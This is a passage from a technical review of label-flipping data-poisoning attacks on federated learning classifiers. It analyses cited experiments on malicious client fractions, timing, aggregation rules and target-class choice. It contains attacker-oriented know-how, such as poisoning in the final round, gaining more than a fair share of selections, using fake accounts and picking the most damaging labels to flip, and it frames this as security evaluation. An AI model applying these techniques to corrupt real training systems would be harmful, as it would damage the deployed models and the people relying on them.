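Training settings can even swamp the attack. Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning Under Attack*, kept the malicious fraction fixed at one client in ten and varied the percentage of labels it flipped, from 1% to 25%. They used two collections of network traffic, known as CIC and UNSW, with a benign and a malicious class in each. On CIC, accuracy was 96.8% without an attack and changed as follows:

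| Labels flipped by the malicious client | Accuracy on CIC |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3% |
| 2% | 5.4% |
| 3% | 96.8% |
| 5% | 77.4% |
| 10% | 3.2% |
| 25% | 92.0% |

The researchers conclude that label flipping fails as an attack, because either the server would notice such large drops or the attack does too little. But the flipped labels probably did not cause the drops. When one client in ten flips 1% of its labels, only about one label in a thousand is false across all clients, and flipping three times as many apparently did no harm. The highest and lowest accuracies, 96.8% and 3.2%, add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the model gave every test example one answer in some runs and the other answer in the rest.

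Without an attack, the clients' average loss on CIC was 0.64 at the end of training, which suggests the model had barely learned, since a model that gives both classes a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. A tiny change can switch such a model from one answer to the other. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was also random, between 0.0001 and 0.0099, so runs may have differed in more than their flipped labels. The paper's attack success rate adds no further evidence, because it is the accuracy on test data with every label flipped, which with two classes equals 100% minus the ordinary accuracy.

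*Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) found a clearer trend in a system without a central server, where each node combines its model with those of its neighbours. The experiment varied the number of malicious nodes and the probability that they flipped each label. Average accuracy fell as either increased, reaching 53%, close to random guessing, when 70 nodes flipped all their labels. The false labels also affected nodes several connections away from the attackers. The experiment is close to a worst case because the malicious nodes were the ones that had classified best on their own before the attack.

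### Where the damage begins

In every experiment that yields a usable curve, damage eventually grew with the number of malicious clients, but it started to grow at different points. Dog recall had already dropped by 7.9 points when 10% of clients were malicious. *SHFL* (2024) tested untargeted label flipping on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 100 clients, evenly distributed data and a small network. Under plain averaging, accuracy first dropped noticeably with 30 malicious clients and dropped further with 40. Accuracy is a fair measure here because the untargeted attack did not confine its damage to one class. Digits overlap less than photographs of cats and dogs, so the point of failure should be closer to half of the clients being malicious.

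In the same paper, label flipping was weak compared with model poisoning. Under a model-poisoning attack on the same system, accuracy fluctuated widely when only five of the 100 clients were malicious.

When data is unevenly distributed across clients, more malicious clients don't necessarily do more damage. In one of Perifanis and Pavlidis's runs, half of the clients were malicious, but the attack had no effect because those malicious clients held only about a fifth of the source-class drawings.

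An attacker can also spread the same number of false labels over more or fewer clients. For example, 8% of all labels are false whether 40% of clients each flip 20% of their labels or 20% of clients each flip 40%. Bhatnagar, Chattanathan and colleagues tested whether the two cases do equal damage in *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack* (2024). They trained seven types of model on MNIST, with 10 or 100 clients, and raised the percentages of malicious clients and flipped labels from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

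Some models kept more of their accuracy when a few clients flipped many labels, and others when many clients flipped a few. The support vector classifier's accuracy differed least between the two cases. As the attack grew, the accuracy of a simple neural network collapsed abruptly with 10 clients but declined more smoothly with 100. A convolutional network, a type designed for images, gave erratic results with 100 clients. Some of these differences may come from incomplete training, because each run lasted only ten rounds and most of the models were less accurate with 100 clients than with 10 before any attack.

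The damage also depends on how the server combines models. In *BRFID* (2026), three clients, one of them malicious, trained an intrusion detector made of decision trees. The server pooled the clients' trees and let them vote on each example instead of averaging parameters, so the honest clients' trees outnumbered the malicious client's two to one. The shared model stayed accurate even when the malicious client flipped 60% of its labels, although that client's own accuracy fell by 15.63 points. Voting counts only the class each tree chooses, whereas plain averaging gives larger updates more influence. The paper predicts that this protection would disappear under plain averaging but does not test it.

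## Client sampling, timing and large deployments

A malicious client affects the shared model only in the rounds for which the server selects it, so the damage done by the same fraction of malicious clients can vary widely with when and how often they take part. Most experiments so far have involved 100 clients or fewer, whereas a system that runs on phones may have millions.

### Early and late poisoning

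Tolpegin and colleagues split their 200-round runs at round 75, when accuracy had started to improve more slowly. Malicious clients took part only before that round in one set of runs and only after it in the other. When the poisoning stopped at round 75, source-class recall recovered quickly and ended at roughly the level of a run without an attack, though a few CIFAR-10 runs took another 50 to 100 rounds to reach that level.

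The effect of late poisoning faded just as fast whenever the server selected fewer malicious clients. Recall could rise by up to 60 points from one round to the next if the second round had four fewer malicious clients. But the final model keeps any damage from the last round, because no later round can repair it. The table compares final source-class recall in late-poisoning runs with and without a malicious client in the last round.

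| Attack | At least one malicious client in last round | None | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane to bird | 73.9% | 82.5% | 8.6 |
| Automobile to truck | 77.3% | 89.4% | 12.1 |
| Dog to cat | 57.5% | 73.1% | 15.6 |
| Trousers to dress | 84.3% | 96.3% | 11.9 |
| Coat to shirt | 51.5% | 89.6% | 38.1 |
| Shirt to T-shirt | 49.8% | 73.2% | 23.4 |

The average difference is 12.1 points for the three CIFAR-10 attacks and 24.5 points for the three Fashion-MNIST attacks.

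For dogs, the last round accounts for most of the average loss at small malicious fractions. With five malicious clients out of 50, about 42% of rounds include at least one, and 42% of 15.6 points is 6.6. The measured loss was 6.1 or 7.9 points, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses. With two malicious clients, the same calculation gives 3.0 points, and the measured loss was 3.2. A server with a clean test set could avoid much of this loss by releasing the best of its last few models, if it checked recall for each class.

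Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, agree that late poisoning does more harm but found that its effects last longer. They compared attacks on CIFAR-10 during the first 120 rounds and during the last 60. Honest training undid the early attack. The late attack usually took several rounds to have an effect, which could then last 30 to 50 rounds. They attribute the recovery to catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's tendency to lose what it learned on one task when it trains on another.

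The attack may have lasted longer because their malicious clients took part so often. Each place in a round had a 60% to 90% chance of going to a malicious client, so the model probably moved much further towards the false labels than it did in Tolpegin and colleagues' timing runs. That doesn't explain why the attack was slower to start.

Late attackers also benefit because honest updates shrink during training, while updates from flipped labels stay long. Wei and colleagues plotted the update lengths on Fashion-MNIST and gave this difference as the reason late poisoning works better.

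*Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested eight types of model and found that label flipping in the middle rounds had little effect, while flipping in the last rounds or throughout training had more. A convolutional network was among the worst affected when the attack came only in the last rounds.

### Attackers who take part more often

Google's Gboard keyboard trains only on phones that are charging and on Wi-Fi, which excludes many honest phones during the day. An attacker can keep its devices plugged in all the time and so get more than its share of places in a training round. Tolpegin and colleagues modelled this with $\alpha$, the probability that each place in a round goes to a malicious client.

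If the draws are independent, five malicious clients out of 50 would hold a majority in about 68% of rounds at $\alpha = 0.6$ and in 99% at $\alpha = 0.9$. Under random selection, they would hold one in only 0.5% of rounds. In runs where the attack began at round 75, greater availability lowered source-class recall further, and the losses exceeded 20 points when at least 10% of clients were malicious.

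When the attacker controlled fewer than 10% of clients, the availability of those clients made little difference, because two malicious clients can fill at most two of the five places in a round, however often they are online. The same limit applies in a larger system if the server selects many more clients per round than the attacker controls.

### Why deployed systems might be safer

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that experiments with a few dozen clients greatly exaggerate the danger of poisoning. Earlier studies of untargeted poisoning typically used 50 to 100 clients, selected all of them in every round and made 20% to 50% of them malicious. In cross-device learning, the clients are thousands to billions of phones or similar devices, and the server selects a tiny fraction of them each round. The researchers consider a malicious fraction of up to 0.1% realistic for data poisoning in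 such systems, and up to 0.01% for model poisoning. These limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from counts of real attacks.

These limits are low mainly because compromising many clients is expensive. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. The attacker could buy cheap phones at about $25 each, rent access to a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or hijack a popular app. They would then have to evade anti-malware software and Android's own integrity checks, and might need engineers to update their code when the target app changes. People with those skills could use their access for bank fraud or ransomware instead. An insider who could reach a tenth of all clients could probably control the server too.

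Even 0.1% of Gboard's installations is a million phones, which would cost $25 million at that price. But much of that expense is specific to model poisoning, since a label flipper doesn't have to break into the training software or keep up with changes to it. The researchers allow for this by setting the label flipper's limit ten times higher. That factor is their judgement, and the case for safety depends heavily on it.

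Random selection also limits how often malicious clients participate. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and the server selects 50 per round, the chance that a round contains no attacker is $0.999^{50}$, or about 95%. In a run of 500 rounds, about 24 would include an attacker, usually just one among the 50 clients. The model would have roughly 20 clean rounds between attacks to recover.

Selection does not reduce the attacker's average share of the updates, though, which remains 0.1%. When the researchers varied the number of clients per round, with 1% of them malicious, the damage from label flipping did not noticeably change. Most of the protection must therefore come from the low fraction of malicious clients.

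### Results under plain averaging

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested the argument on three datasets with uneven data. FEMNIST contains 671,585 handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes, which they divided among 34,000 clients. They divided CIFAR-10 among 1,000 clients, and Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, among 5,000. Their attack flipped every label a malicious client held, using whichever of the fixed and dynamic rules did more damage on that dataset. The paper's introduction gives these accuracies under plain averaging:

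| Dataset | No attack | Label flipping, 0.1% malicious | Model poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The introduction and results section give different figures for FEMNIST. In the results section, accuracy without an attack is 82.3%, and label flipping lowers it by about 5 points and model poisoning by about 2. In the introduction, the drops are 2 points for label flipping and 10 for model poisoning, which reverses which attack is worse. Whichever figures are correct, label flipping lowered accuracy by at most about 5 points at the highest malicious fraction the researchers consider realistic.

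Whether 5 points is a small loss depends on the application. To explain its focus on untargeted attacks, the paper describes a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant for a deployed system, since it could give a competitor an advantage. Its results section, however, describes a loss of 5 points as evidence of robustness.

Their measure also favours the defender. They define damage as the drop in the highest accuracy the model reaches over all rounds, so an attack that ruins the last few rounds could score close to zero. That makes sense if the operator tests every round's model and keeps the best one, but it would miss the last-round damage that Tolpegin and colleagues measured.

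### Limiting each client's data

These losses also required unusually large amounts of flipped data. An average honest client held about 20 examples on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10, while Shejwalkar and colleagues gave each malicious client 20,000 flipped examples on FEMNIST and 50,000 on CIFAR-10. They produced these by pooling the data of all malicious clients, adding random noise to make new variants and flipping the labels. A client that trains on more flipped data sends an update that has a larger norm and raises the loss on correctly labelled data more.

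A phone can process only so much data during a round, so the researchers take 100 times the average amount as a realistic maximum. Within that limit, they report negligible damage under plain averaging even when 10% of clients were malicious. Later in the paper, they more cautiously describe the losses under plain averaging as "non-trivial and dataset dependent".

The figures for larger amounts of data are also hard to reconcile. For FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the paper reports negligible losses with up to 1,000 times the average amount of data and up to 1% malicious clients. Yet the 20,000 flipped FEMNIST examples in the main test were also about 1,000 times the average, and they caused losses of 2 or 5 points with only 0.1% of clients malicious.

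The researchers conclude that limiting the size of each client's dataset would be a simple and highly effective defence. It would also stop an attacker from gaining aggregation weight by copying its data, as in Fung and colleagues' example. The server can't see how much data a client really has, so the training software on the device would have to enforce the limit. That should work against a label flipper, which doesn't alter the software, but a model poisoner could bypass the limit.

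Larger datasets on honest clients also help. With an average of 50 examples per client on CIFAR-10 or 200 on FEMNIST, plain averaging withstood label flipping by 1% of clients, even when each malicious client used 100 times the average amount of data. The researchers therefore suggest that requiring a minimum dataset size per client would improve robustness.

### Three robust rules

Shejwalkar and colleagues repeated the attacks against three alternatives to plain averaging. Norm bounding shortens any update that exceeds a set length. Multi-Krum averages only the updates that lie closest to the others, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging the rest. Without an attack, none of them reduced accuracy much. On CIFAR-10, norm bounding and the trimmed mean matched plain averaging's 86.6%, and Multi-Krum reached 86.2%.

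With 0.1% of clients flipping labels, accuracy fell by at most 1 point under each of these rules on all three datasets. With 1% of clients malicious, accuracy still fell by less than 1 point in most settings. Label flipping was effective against norm bounding only when a much larger share of clients was malicious, such as 10%.

Under Multi-Krum, an attacker has to trade off doing damage against avoiding rejection. On FEMNIST, where the average client in this test held 23.7 examples, Multi-Krum rejected most malicious updates when the attacker trained on slightly more flipped examples than that. It accepted most of them when the attacker used about ten examples, but updates from so little data can't change the model much. The researchers tried amounts between half and three times the average and reported the most damaging one.

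Norm bounding, the simplest rule, did as well as the others. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean have theoretical guarantees for malicious fractions up to 25%, but when 10% of FEMNIST clients were malicious, attacks did more damage under the trimmed mean than under norm bounding. Norm bounding also takes about as much computation as plain averaging. Multi-Krum compares every update with every other, which takes a lot of computation when a server selects up to 5,000 clients per round.

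### Label flipping compared with model poisoning

Under plain averaging, a model poisoner can multiply its update by any number. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest $10^{20}$, which is enough for a single selected client to destroy the model. A larger round is more likely to include at least one attacker, so selecting more clients per round made model poisoning more damaging. It left the effect of label flipping unchanged because a label flipper can't scale its update this way.

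This makes the small loss from model poisoning in the paper's results look odd. With 0.01% of FEMNIST clients malicious and 50 selected per round, the server has about a 92% chance of selecting an attacker at least once in 500 rounds. How the paper measures damage may explain the small loss, since a model that reaches 80% accuracy before an attacker destroys it still counts as having reached 80%.

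The difference between the attacks was much smaller under the robust rules. The researchers ran their strongest model-poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, ten times the limit they had set. Accuracy under norm bounding fell by less than 5 points, and Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected.

In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, model poisoning reduced a convolutional network and two kinds of recurrent network to essentially random answers when the server did not filter outliers. Label flipping had a substantial effect on only some of the models.

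The 2019 survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* conjectures that model poisoning is provably stronger than data poisoning, but notes that nobody had stated this formally. It also suggests that a defence against arbitrary updates may assume too strong an attacker when malicious clients can change only their data.

### Does averaging dilute false labels?

In a passage on backdoors in their 2026 review, Nguyen and colleagues write that averaging may also dilute false labels so much that the attack fails. They cite *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018), but the experiment in that paper involved neither a backdoor trigger nor a whole class.

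Bhagoji and colleagues divided Fashion-MNIST evenly among ten clients, all of which took part in every round. One malicious client tried to make the shared model classify a particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. In this model-poisoning attack, the client trained on the false label and multiplied its update by ten, which cancelled the division by ten in the average. After three rounds, the model gave the wrong label with high confidence and still performed well on other images.

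The researchers then tried data poisoning by adding up to 1,000 copies of the sandal image, labelled as sneakers, to the malicious client's data. In some runs they also added slight noise to the copies. The attack had no effect. Multiplying the resulting update by ten did not solve the problem, because it amplified everything else the client had learned and damaged the model as a whole.

The one-half rule would predict this failure. Fashion-MNIST has 6,000 correctly labelled training images of sandals, so the 1,000 false copies made up only about 14% of the sandal images in training. A single test image is also a poor measure of damage across a class. When 10% of clients relabelled dogs as cats, Tolpegin and colleagues' model lost about 8 points of recall on dogs, so a test on one dog would probably have missed the damage. Averaging weakens the effect of false labels, but the experiment doesn't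 show that it makes flipping a whole class harmless.

### One class, fake accounts and small federations

Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusions concern untargeted attacks and are based on overall accuracy, which would barely fall if a model failed on one of Purchase's 100 classes. They did not test an attack on a single class, and they acknowledge in their appendix that label flipping can plant a backdoor even in a system with advanced defences.

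An attacker with 0.1% of clients may have far more than 0.1% of the examples of a rare class. Suppose a class occurs on only 1,000 of a million honest phones. An attacker with another 1,000 phones could supply half of all examples of that class by filling those phones with mislabeled ones.

The low malicious fraction also depends on the operator keeping out fake accounts, which security researchers call Sybils. Fung and colleagues point out that an attacker who can create enough of them will outweigh any number of honest clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that an operator facing millions of fake accounts should improve its identity checks before it deploys federated learning. That is sensible advice, but fake accounts are common. Their paper cites a 2019 CNN report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion of them that year.

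*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested how fake clients affect a group of hospitals. Three defences failed when fake clients made up 50% or 60% of the total. One of these defences compared each update's length with the median, and with 15 fake clients the median itself came from a fake client. The paper proposes an identity check that would exclude fake clients but not a genuine hospital that inverts its own labels, which the paper tests as a separate attack.

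Shejwalkar and colleagues report that data poisoning had no impact in cross-silo federated learning, where the clients are a small number of institutions, even under plain averaging. They simulated 50 institutions, such as banks, that all took part in every round. The attackers were a small percentage of the institutions' customers, and each supplied up to 100 times the usual amount of data. The attack failed when the attackers were spread evenly, because honest customers outnumbered them in each institution, and also when they were concentrated in a few institutions, because most institutions were still honest.

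That result assumes honest institutions. The researchers argue that a bank or hospital is unlikely to attack its partners, since it has signed a contract and could face criminal charges. If one did, it would be a large part of the federation, because a cross-silo system, as they define it, can have as few as two members. One hospital in a group of ten is 10% of the clients, which is 100 times the limit for phones.

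Perifanis and Pavlidis tested an attack on one class in a group of that size. Three of their ten clients relabelled drawings of circles as donuts. These clients happened to hold 64.3% of all the circles, and circles were about a ninth of the training drawings, so roughly 7% of the whole dataset had false labels. After 50 rounds, the model classified 12.6% of the test circles as donuts, which is modest damage for such a large share of one class.

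### Recent re-evaluations

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) revisited the gap between research and practice by simulating 100 clients with uneven data, varying computing power and unreliable connections. The server randomly selected ten clients per round, and between 1% and 10% of the clients were malicious. Their software includes label flipping, but the paper reports results only for backdoors because the tests of untargeted attacks were incomplete.

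The backdoor results partly support Shejwalkar and colleagues. Under idealised conditions, several attacks succeeded almost completely on many datasets. Under the more realistic conditions, several attacks still worked well on images and text, but success varied widely with the attack and the dataset. More malicious clients did not always do more damage. Chen and colleagues averaged their results over the last 10% of rounds, so the outcome depends less on which clients take part in the final round.

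One of their calculations overstates how much random selection protects against attacks. They put the chance of an attack lasting five consecutive rounds at 0.001%, because each client has a one-in-ten chance of selection per round, but that figure applies only to one particular client. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, about 67% of rounds include at least one of them, and the chance of five such rounds in a row is about 13%.

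Studies of new attacks still use fractions of malicious clients well above the proposed limits. *XFED* (2026), which introduces a model-poisoning attack, simulated 10,000 clients and selected 1% of them per round, much as a deployed system might. But it made between 1% and 30% of the clients malicious, and even 1% is 100 times the fraction that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning.

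Operators may not be using the low-compute defences that performed well in these tests. Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 federated learning platforms from companies and universities. All 14 offered plain averaging, and 11 listed no defence against poisoning.

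## Which classes the attacker chooses

An attacker who flips the labels of one class confines most of the damage to that class, while one who flips every class harms the whole model, which an operator will notice sooner. Flipping one class also makes fewer labels false. If 10% of clients are malicious and ten classes are equally common, flipping one class makes 1% of all training labels false, and flipping every class makes 10% false. With 100 classes, flipping one makes only 0.1% false. The smaller share doesn't protect the attacked class, because the one-half rule depends on that class's own examples, and 10% of those are mislabelled in every case.

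### One class in the overall accuracy

When $C$ classes are equally common in the test set, overall accuracy is the average of their recalls. If $r_s$ is recall on the source class and $r_t$ recall on the target class, an attack changes accuracy by

$$\Delta A = \frac{1}{C}\Big(\Delta r_s + \Delta r_t + \sum_{i \neq s,t} \Delta r_i\Big)$$

If source-class recall falls by 30 points and nothing else changes, accuracy on a balanced test set falls by 3 points with ten classes and by 0.3 points with 100. Even misclassifying every source-class image lowers accuracy by at most 10 points with ten classes and 1 point with 100. An attacker who lowers recall by 30 points on three of ten classes lowers accuracy by 9 points, which is much harder to overlook. In an uneven test set, each class's drop in recall is weighted by its share of the test images instead of by $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes.

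The sketch-recognition experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis follows this arithmetic closely. Their test set has 5,000 drawings, 500 of them circles, so each misread circle adds 0.2 percentage points to the attack success rate but takes only 0.02 points off accuracy. When the share of relabelled circles rose from 2.2% to 64.3%, the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 12.6%, or 60 more misread circles. Accuracy fell from 97.64% to 96.48%, or 58 fewer correctly classified drawings.

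Such small changes are easy to mistake for chance. In a 100-class task, a 30-point loss of recall on one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.3 points. On a test set of 10,000 images, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, which is larger than that drop. Recall on the attacked class is measured on only 100 of those images, so its standard error is about 4 points, but a 30-point loss would still be obvious.

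Honest clients can use the same dilution. In *Poison to Detect* (2025), some clients deliberately mislabel some of their own data as part of a detection method. Each picks its least frequent class, which makes up at most $1/C$ of its examples when there are $C$ classes. In a ten-class task, flipping half of that class therefore corrupts at most 5% of the client's labels. *Poison to Detect* argues that with nearly even data, the loss of accuracy is proportional to this share, but the argument does not cover recall on the flipped class.

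### Damage to each class

Tolpegin and colleagues measured how recall changed for the source class, the target class and all other classes when 10% of clients were malicious. The last column is calculated from their figures using the formula above.

| Attack | Source-class recall | Target-class recall | Other eight classes, summed | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane to bird | −6.28 | +1.58 | +0.34 | −0.4 |
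| Automobile to truck | −6.22 | +2.28 | +0.16 | −0.4 |
| Dog to cat | −6.12 | +3.00 | +0.17 | −0.3 |
| Trousers to dress | −2.23 | +0.25 | +0.01 | −0.2 |
| Coat to shirt | −9.96 | +2.40 | +0.09 | −0.7 |
| Shirt to T-shirt | −8.87 | +2.59 | +0.20 | −0.6 |

The combined change across the other eight classes was at most 0.34 percentage points, though gains and losses in individual classes could have cancelled out. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in all six attacks.

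The gain on the target class makes the attack harder to see, but it isn't a real improvement, because the model also labels more dogs as cats. Those mistakes don't affect recall on cats. Precision, the percentage of "cat" answers that are correct, would account for them, but it is not among the paper's measures.

### Are similar classes easier to flip?

It seems natural that an attacker should pick two classes the model already confuses. Tolpegin and colleagues chose their pairs to test this, using the number of source-class test images that an unpoisoned model assigned to the target class. For CIFAR-10, the losses in source-class recall at each malicious fraction were:

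| Attack | Confusions without attack | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane to bird | 16 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 14.1 | 48.3 | 73.0 | 70.5 |
| Automobile to truck | 56 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 36.3 | 49.2 | 54.7 |
| Dog to cat | 200 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |

Airplanes had the fewest confusions without an attack, but they lost the most recall at four of the seven fractions of malicious clients. Dogs lost the most at only two. On Fashion-MNIST, shirts had the most confusions (118) but never lost the most recall. Trousers, with only 18 confusions, lost the most when 30% and 40% of clients were malicious, and coats, with 51, lost the most at the other five fractions. The researchers conclude that confusion without an attack doesn't necessarily predict vulnerability, and that an attacker may find it hard to identify the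 most vulnerable pair of classes.

The count overstates the airplanes' lead over the dogs. At 40% and 50%, dog recall had reached zero and could fall no further. Airplane recall was about 82% in late-poisoning runs with no malicious client in the last round, so a loss of 73 points still left some. At 2%, the difference is about as large as the spread between runs. At 10%, the lead is 2.3 points in this table but only 0.2 in the class-by-class one. These figures therefore don't show that distinct classes are easier to attack, but they do show that confusion is a poor guide to recall loss, since airplanes had less than a tenth of the dogs' confusions and lost almost as much recall at 30%.

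The experiment did not test why this happened, and there are several possible explanations. One is that the unpoisoned model already misclassified 200 of the 1,000 dog images as cats. An attack can only reduce recall on images the model would otherwise classify correctly, so this limits how much further dog recall can fall.

False labels may also have a stronger effect on a class the model already classifies confidently. If the model gives an airplane a probability of 0.95, the gradient at the airplane neuron is −0.05 for an honest client and +0.95 for one that flips the label, which is 19 times as large. For the dog in the earlier example, the gradients were −0.3 and +0.7, a ratio of about 2.3. Shah and Ghosh derive a related result for image generators, where flipped labels close the gap between the source and target classes faster when the classes are more distinct. But Tolpegin and colleagues'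 last-round results suggest the opposite for classifiers, since a malicious client in the last round reduced recall more for dogs than for airplanes.

The experiment also covered only six of the 180 possible ordered pairs of source and target classes in its two ten-class datasets. Differences between the source classes, such as how varied their images are, could outweigh any effect of similarity.

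### Choosing a target for a fixed source

The effect of similarity is clearer when the source class stays the same and only the target varies. In *Semi-Targeted Model Poisoning Attack on Federated Learning via Backward Error Analysis*, Sun, Ochiai and Sakuma (2022) consider an attacker who doesn't care which wrong answer the model gives, such as a spammer who wants an email to land in any category except spam. The attacker runs its images through the shared model, averages the features of each class and picks as its target the class whose average is closest to the source's. The researchers reason that a nearby target needs only a small change to the model, which is more likely to survive averaging with honest updates.

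The experiments used 100 clients, with data split evenly among them and ten clients taking part in each round. The attack began once the shared model had converged. The source class was the third class of each dataset, such as the digit 2 in MNIST. The table gives attack success rates averaged over MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

| Malicious fraction | Label flipping, average over targets | Flipping and rescaling, average over targets | Flipping and rescaling, nearest target |
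|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.0% | 18.5% | 51.5% |
| 5% | 41.8% | 38.0% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 65.7% | 68.5% | 84.7% |

The last two columns are the fairer comparison because in both, the malicious client adjusts the length of its update to match that of a typical honest one. A client that only flips labels couldn't do this. The rates are the highest reached in 50 rounds, so they overstate the success of every attack in the table.

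On MNIST, choosing the nearest target raised the attack success rate at 1% from 5.1% to 38.7%. The model's ordinary errors can't explain this increase. The success rate does include images that the model would have misclassified as the target without an attack, which inflates it more when the target is near the source. But the model classified about 99% of the other digits correctly, so it probably confused few 2s without an attack. The result doesn't contradict Tolpegin and colleagues, who changed the source and the target together and measured lost recall.

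An attacker may not hold examples of every class. Sun and colleagues' second method needs only source-class images: it tries each false label in turn and chooses the one that produces the smallest gradient in the last layer. The softmax gradient shows what this selects. For an image with predicted probabilities $p$ and false label $c$, the squared length of the gradient at the output scores is

$$\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_c$$

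which is smallest when $p_c$ is largest. For a single image, then, the method picks the wrong class that the model finds most plausible. It averaged 36.1% success with 1% of clients malicious, but only 3.7% on Fashion-MNIST, less than ordinary flipping achieved there. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes the gradient method as Sun and colleagues' answer to uneven data, where one client's features no longer reflect how the classes lie overall.

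An attacker can also make classes more similar. *Partner in Crime* (2024) proposes altering data from other classes as well as the source, so that their features overlap and the boundary between source and target blurs. This strengthens a one-class attack without relying only on flipping source labels directly to the target.

### Fixed and dynamic flips of every label

The fixed rule $y \to C-1-y$ ignores similarity between classes. It pairs them by their position in the list, so in CIFAR-10 it swaps dogs with deer and airplanes with trucks. Because it swaps labels in both directions, it is weaker than a one-way flip at low malicious fractions. Suppose the rule swapped dogs with cats, and the blurry photograph has a 60% chance of being a dog and a 40% chance of being a cat. If a share $q$ of each class carries the other's label, the chance of a "dog" label is $0.6(1-q) + 0.4q$ and the chance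 of a "cat" label is $0.4(1-q) + 0.6q$. "Dog" remains the more likely label until $q$ reaches one half, compared with one sixth for a one-way flip from dog to cat.

Shejwalkar and colleagues' dynamic rule instead gives each image the label to which a surrogate model assigns the lowest probability. By the formula above, that label produces the longest gradient, the opposite of what Sun and colleagues' method selects for. An attacker using the dynamic rule wants to disturb the whole model as much as possible, while Sun and colleagues' attacker wants to move a single class across the nearest boundary.

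The gain in length can be small. For the dog with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the flipped gradient has a length of 1.07 if the false label is the second class and 1.16 if it is the third. The dynamic rule may also spread one class's false labels over several targets, which raises the share of labels that must be flipped to change the best answer. These opposing effects might explain why neither rule did more damage on every dataset, though Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test the reason.

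The dynamic rule works best when the surrogate resembles the shared model, but the attacker may not know the right architecture. Querying the app may not reveal it, because the model that serves users on a device is separate from the one in training. In the FEMNIST test where a mismatched surrogate weakened the attack, the shared model used the LeNet architecture and the surrogate was a different convolutional network. The fixed rule avoids this problem because it requires only the list of classes.

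*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) tested both rules with one malicious client out of ten. Its dynamic attacker used the shared model in each round, so it didn't need a surrogate that might be inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging stayed close to its no-attack accuracy under either rule when data was even or mildly uneven. The dynamic rule did more damage to some alternatives to plain averaging, including the trimmed mean on mildly uneven data.

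### Choosing individual examples

An attacker with a limited number of label flips can choose them image by image. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi work out the best choice for softmax regression under plain averaging. Their attacker sees the model and the honest gradient in each round. For every image it controls, it picks the class whose score the honest step would lower most as the candidate false label. It then ranks the images by how much each flip would oppose the honest gradient, and flips the labels of the top-ranked images until it reaches its limit.

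This choice is provably the most obstructive for a single training step, though not necessarily over a whole training run. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with evenly distributed data, it generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random flips, including on a small neural network that the proof doesn't cover. The reported damage was severe with as few as 5% of labels changed.

For the same total number of flips, this attacker often did more damage when it had access to more examples and flipped a smaller share of them, probably because it had more images to choose from. The researchers examined this most closely in the simple task of telling handwritten 0s from 1s.

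Rezaei, Taheri and Nowroozi (2026), in *Defense strategies in federated learning against adversarial attacks*, apply a similar idea to network traffic from connected devices. Their attack flips only labels rated as having a high impact on the model, and they report that it does significantly more damage than conventional attacks on two datasets. Selecting examples this way makes label flipping less simple for the attacker. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's version requires fresh labels in every round and full knowledge of the model, although they suggest that the attacker could instead use a surrogate model trained on its own data.

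## Uneven data across clients

An attacker can relabel only the examples that its own clients hold. When data is spread evenly, the share of a class that the attacker can relabel matches the share of clients it controls, but the two can differ widely when data is uneven, because a few clients may hold most of a class while others hold almost none of it.

### What the attacker's clients hold

Let $n_{k,s}$ be the number of source-class examples at client $k$, and let $M$ be the set of malicious clients. If they relabel all their source-class examples, the relabelled share under plain averaging is

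$$q = \frac{\sum_{k \in M} n_{k,s}}{\sum_{k} n_{k,s}}$$

Clients without any source-class examples add nothing to either sum. Such a malicious client has nothing to flip, so it trains on correct labels. An honest one has no correctly labelled dogs to counteract the mislabelled ones. It even lowers the dog score slightly, because training on any picture labelled as something else does that.

In one experiment in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, each of 100 clients held examples of a single digit, and only ten clients held 7s. Four of those ten relabelled their 7s as 1s. The attackers were 4% of all clients but held about 40% of the source-class examples, and only six honest clients had correctly labelled 7s to counteract the attack.

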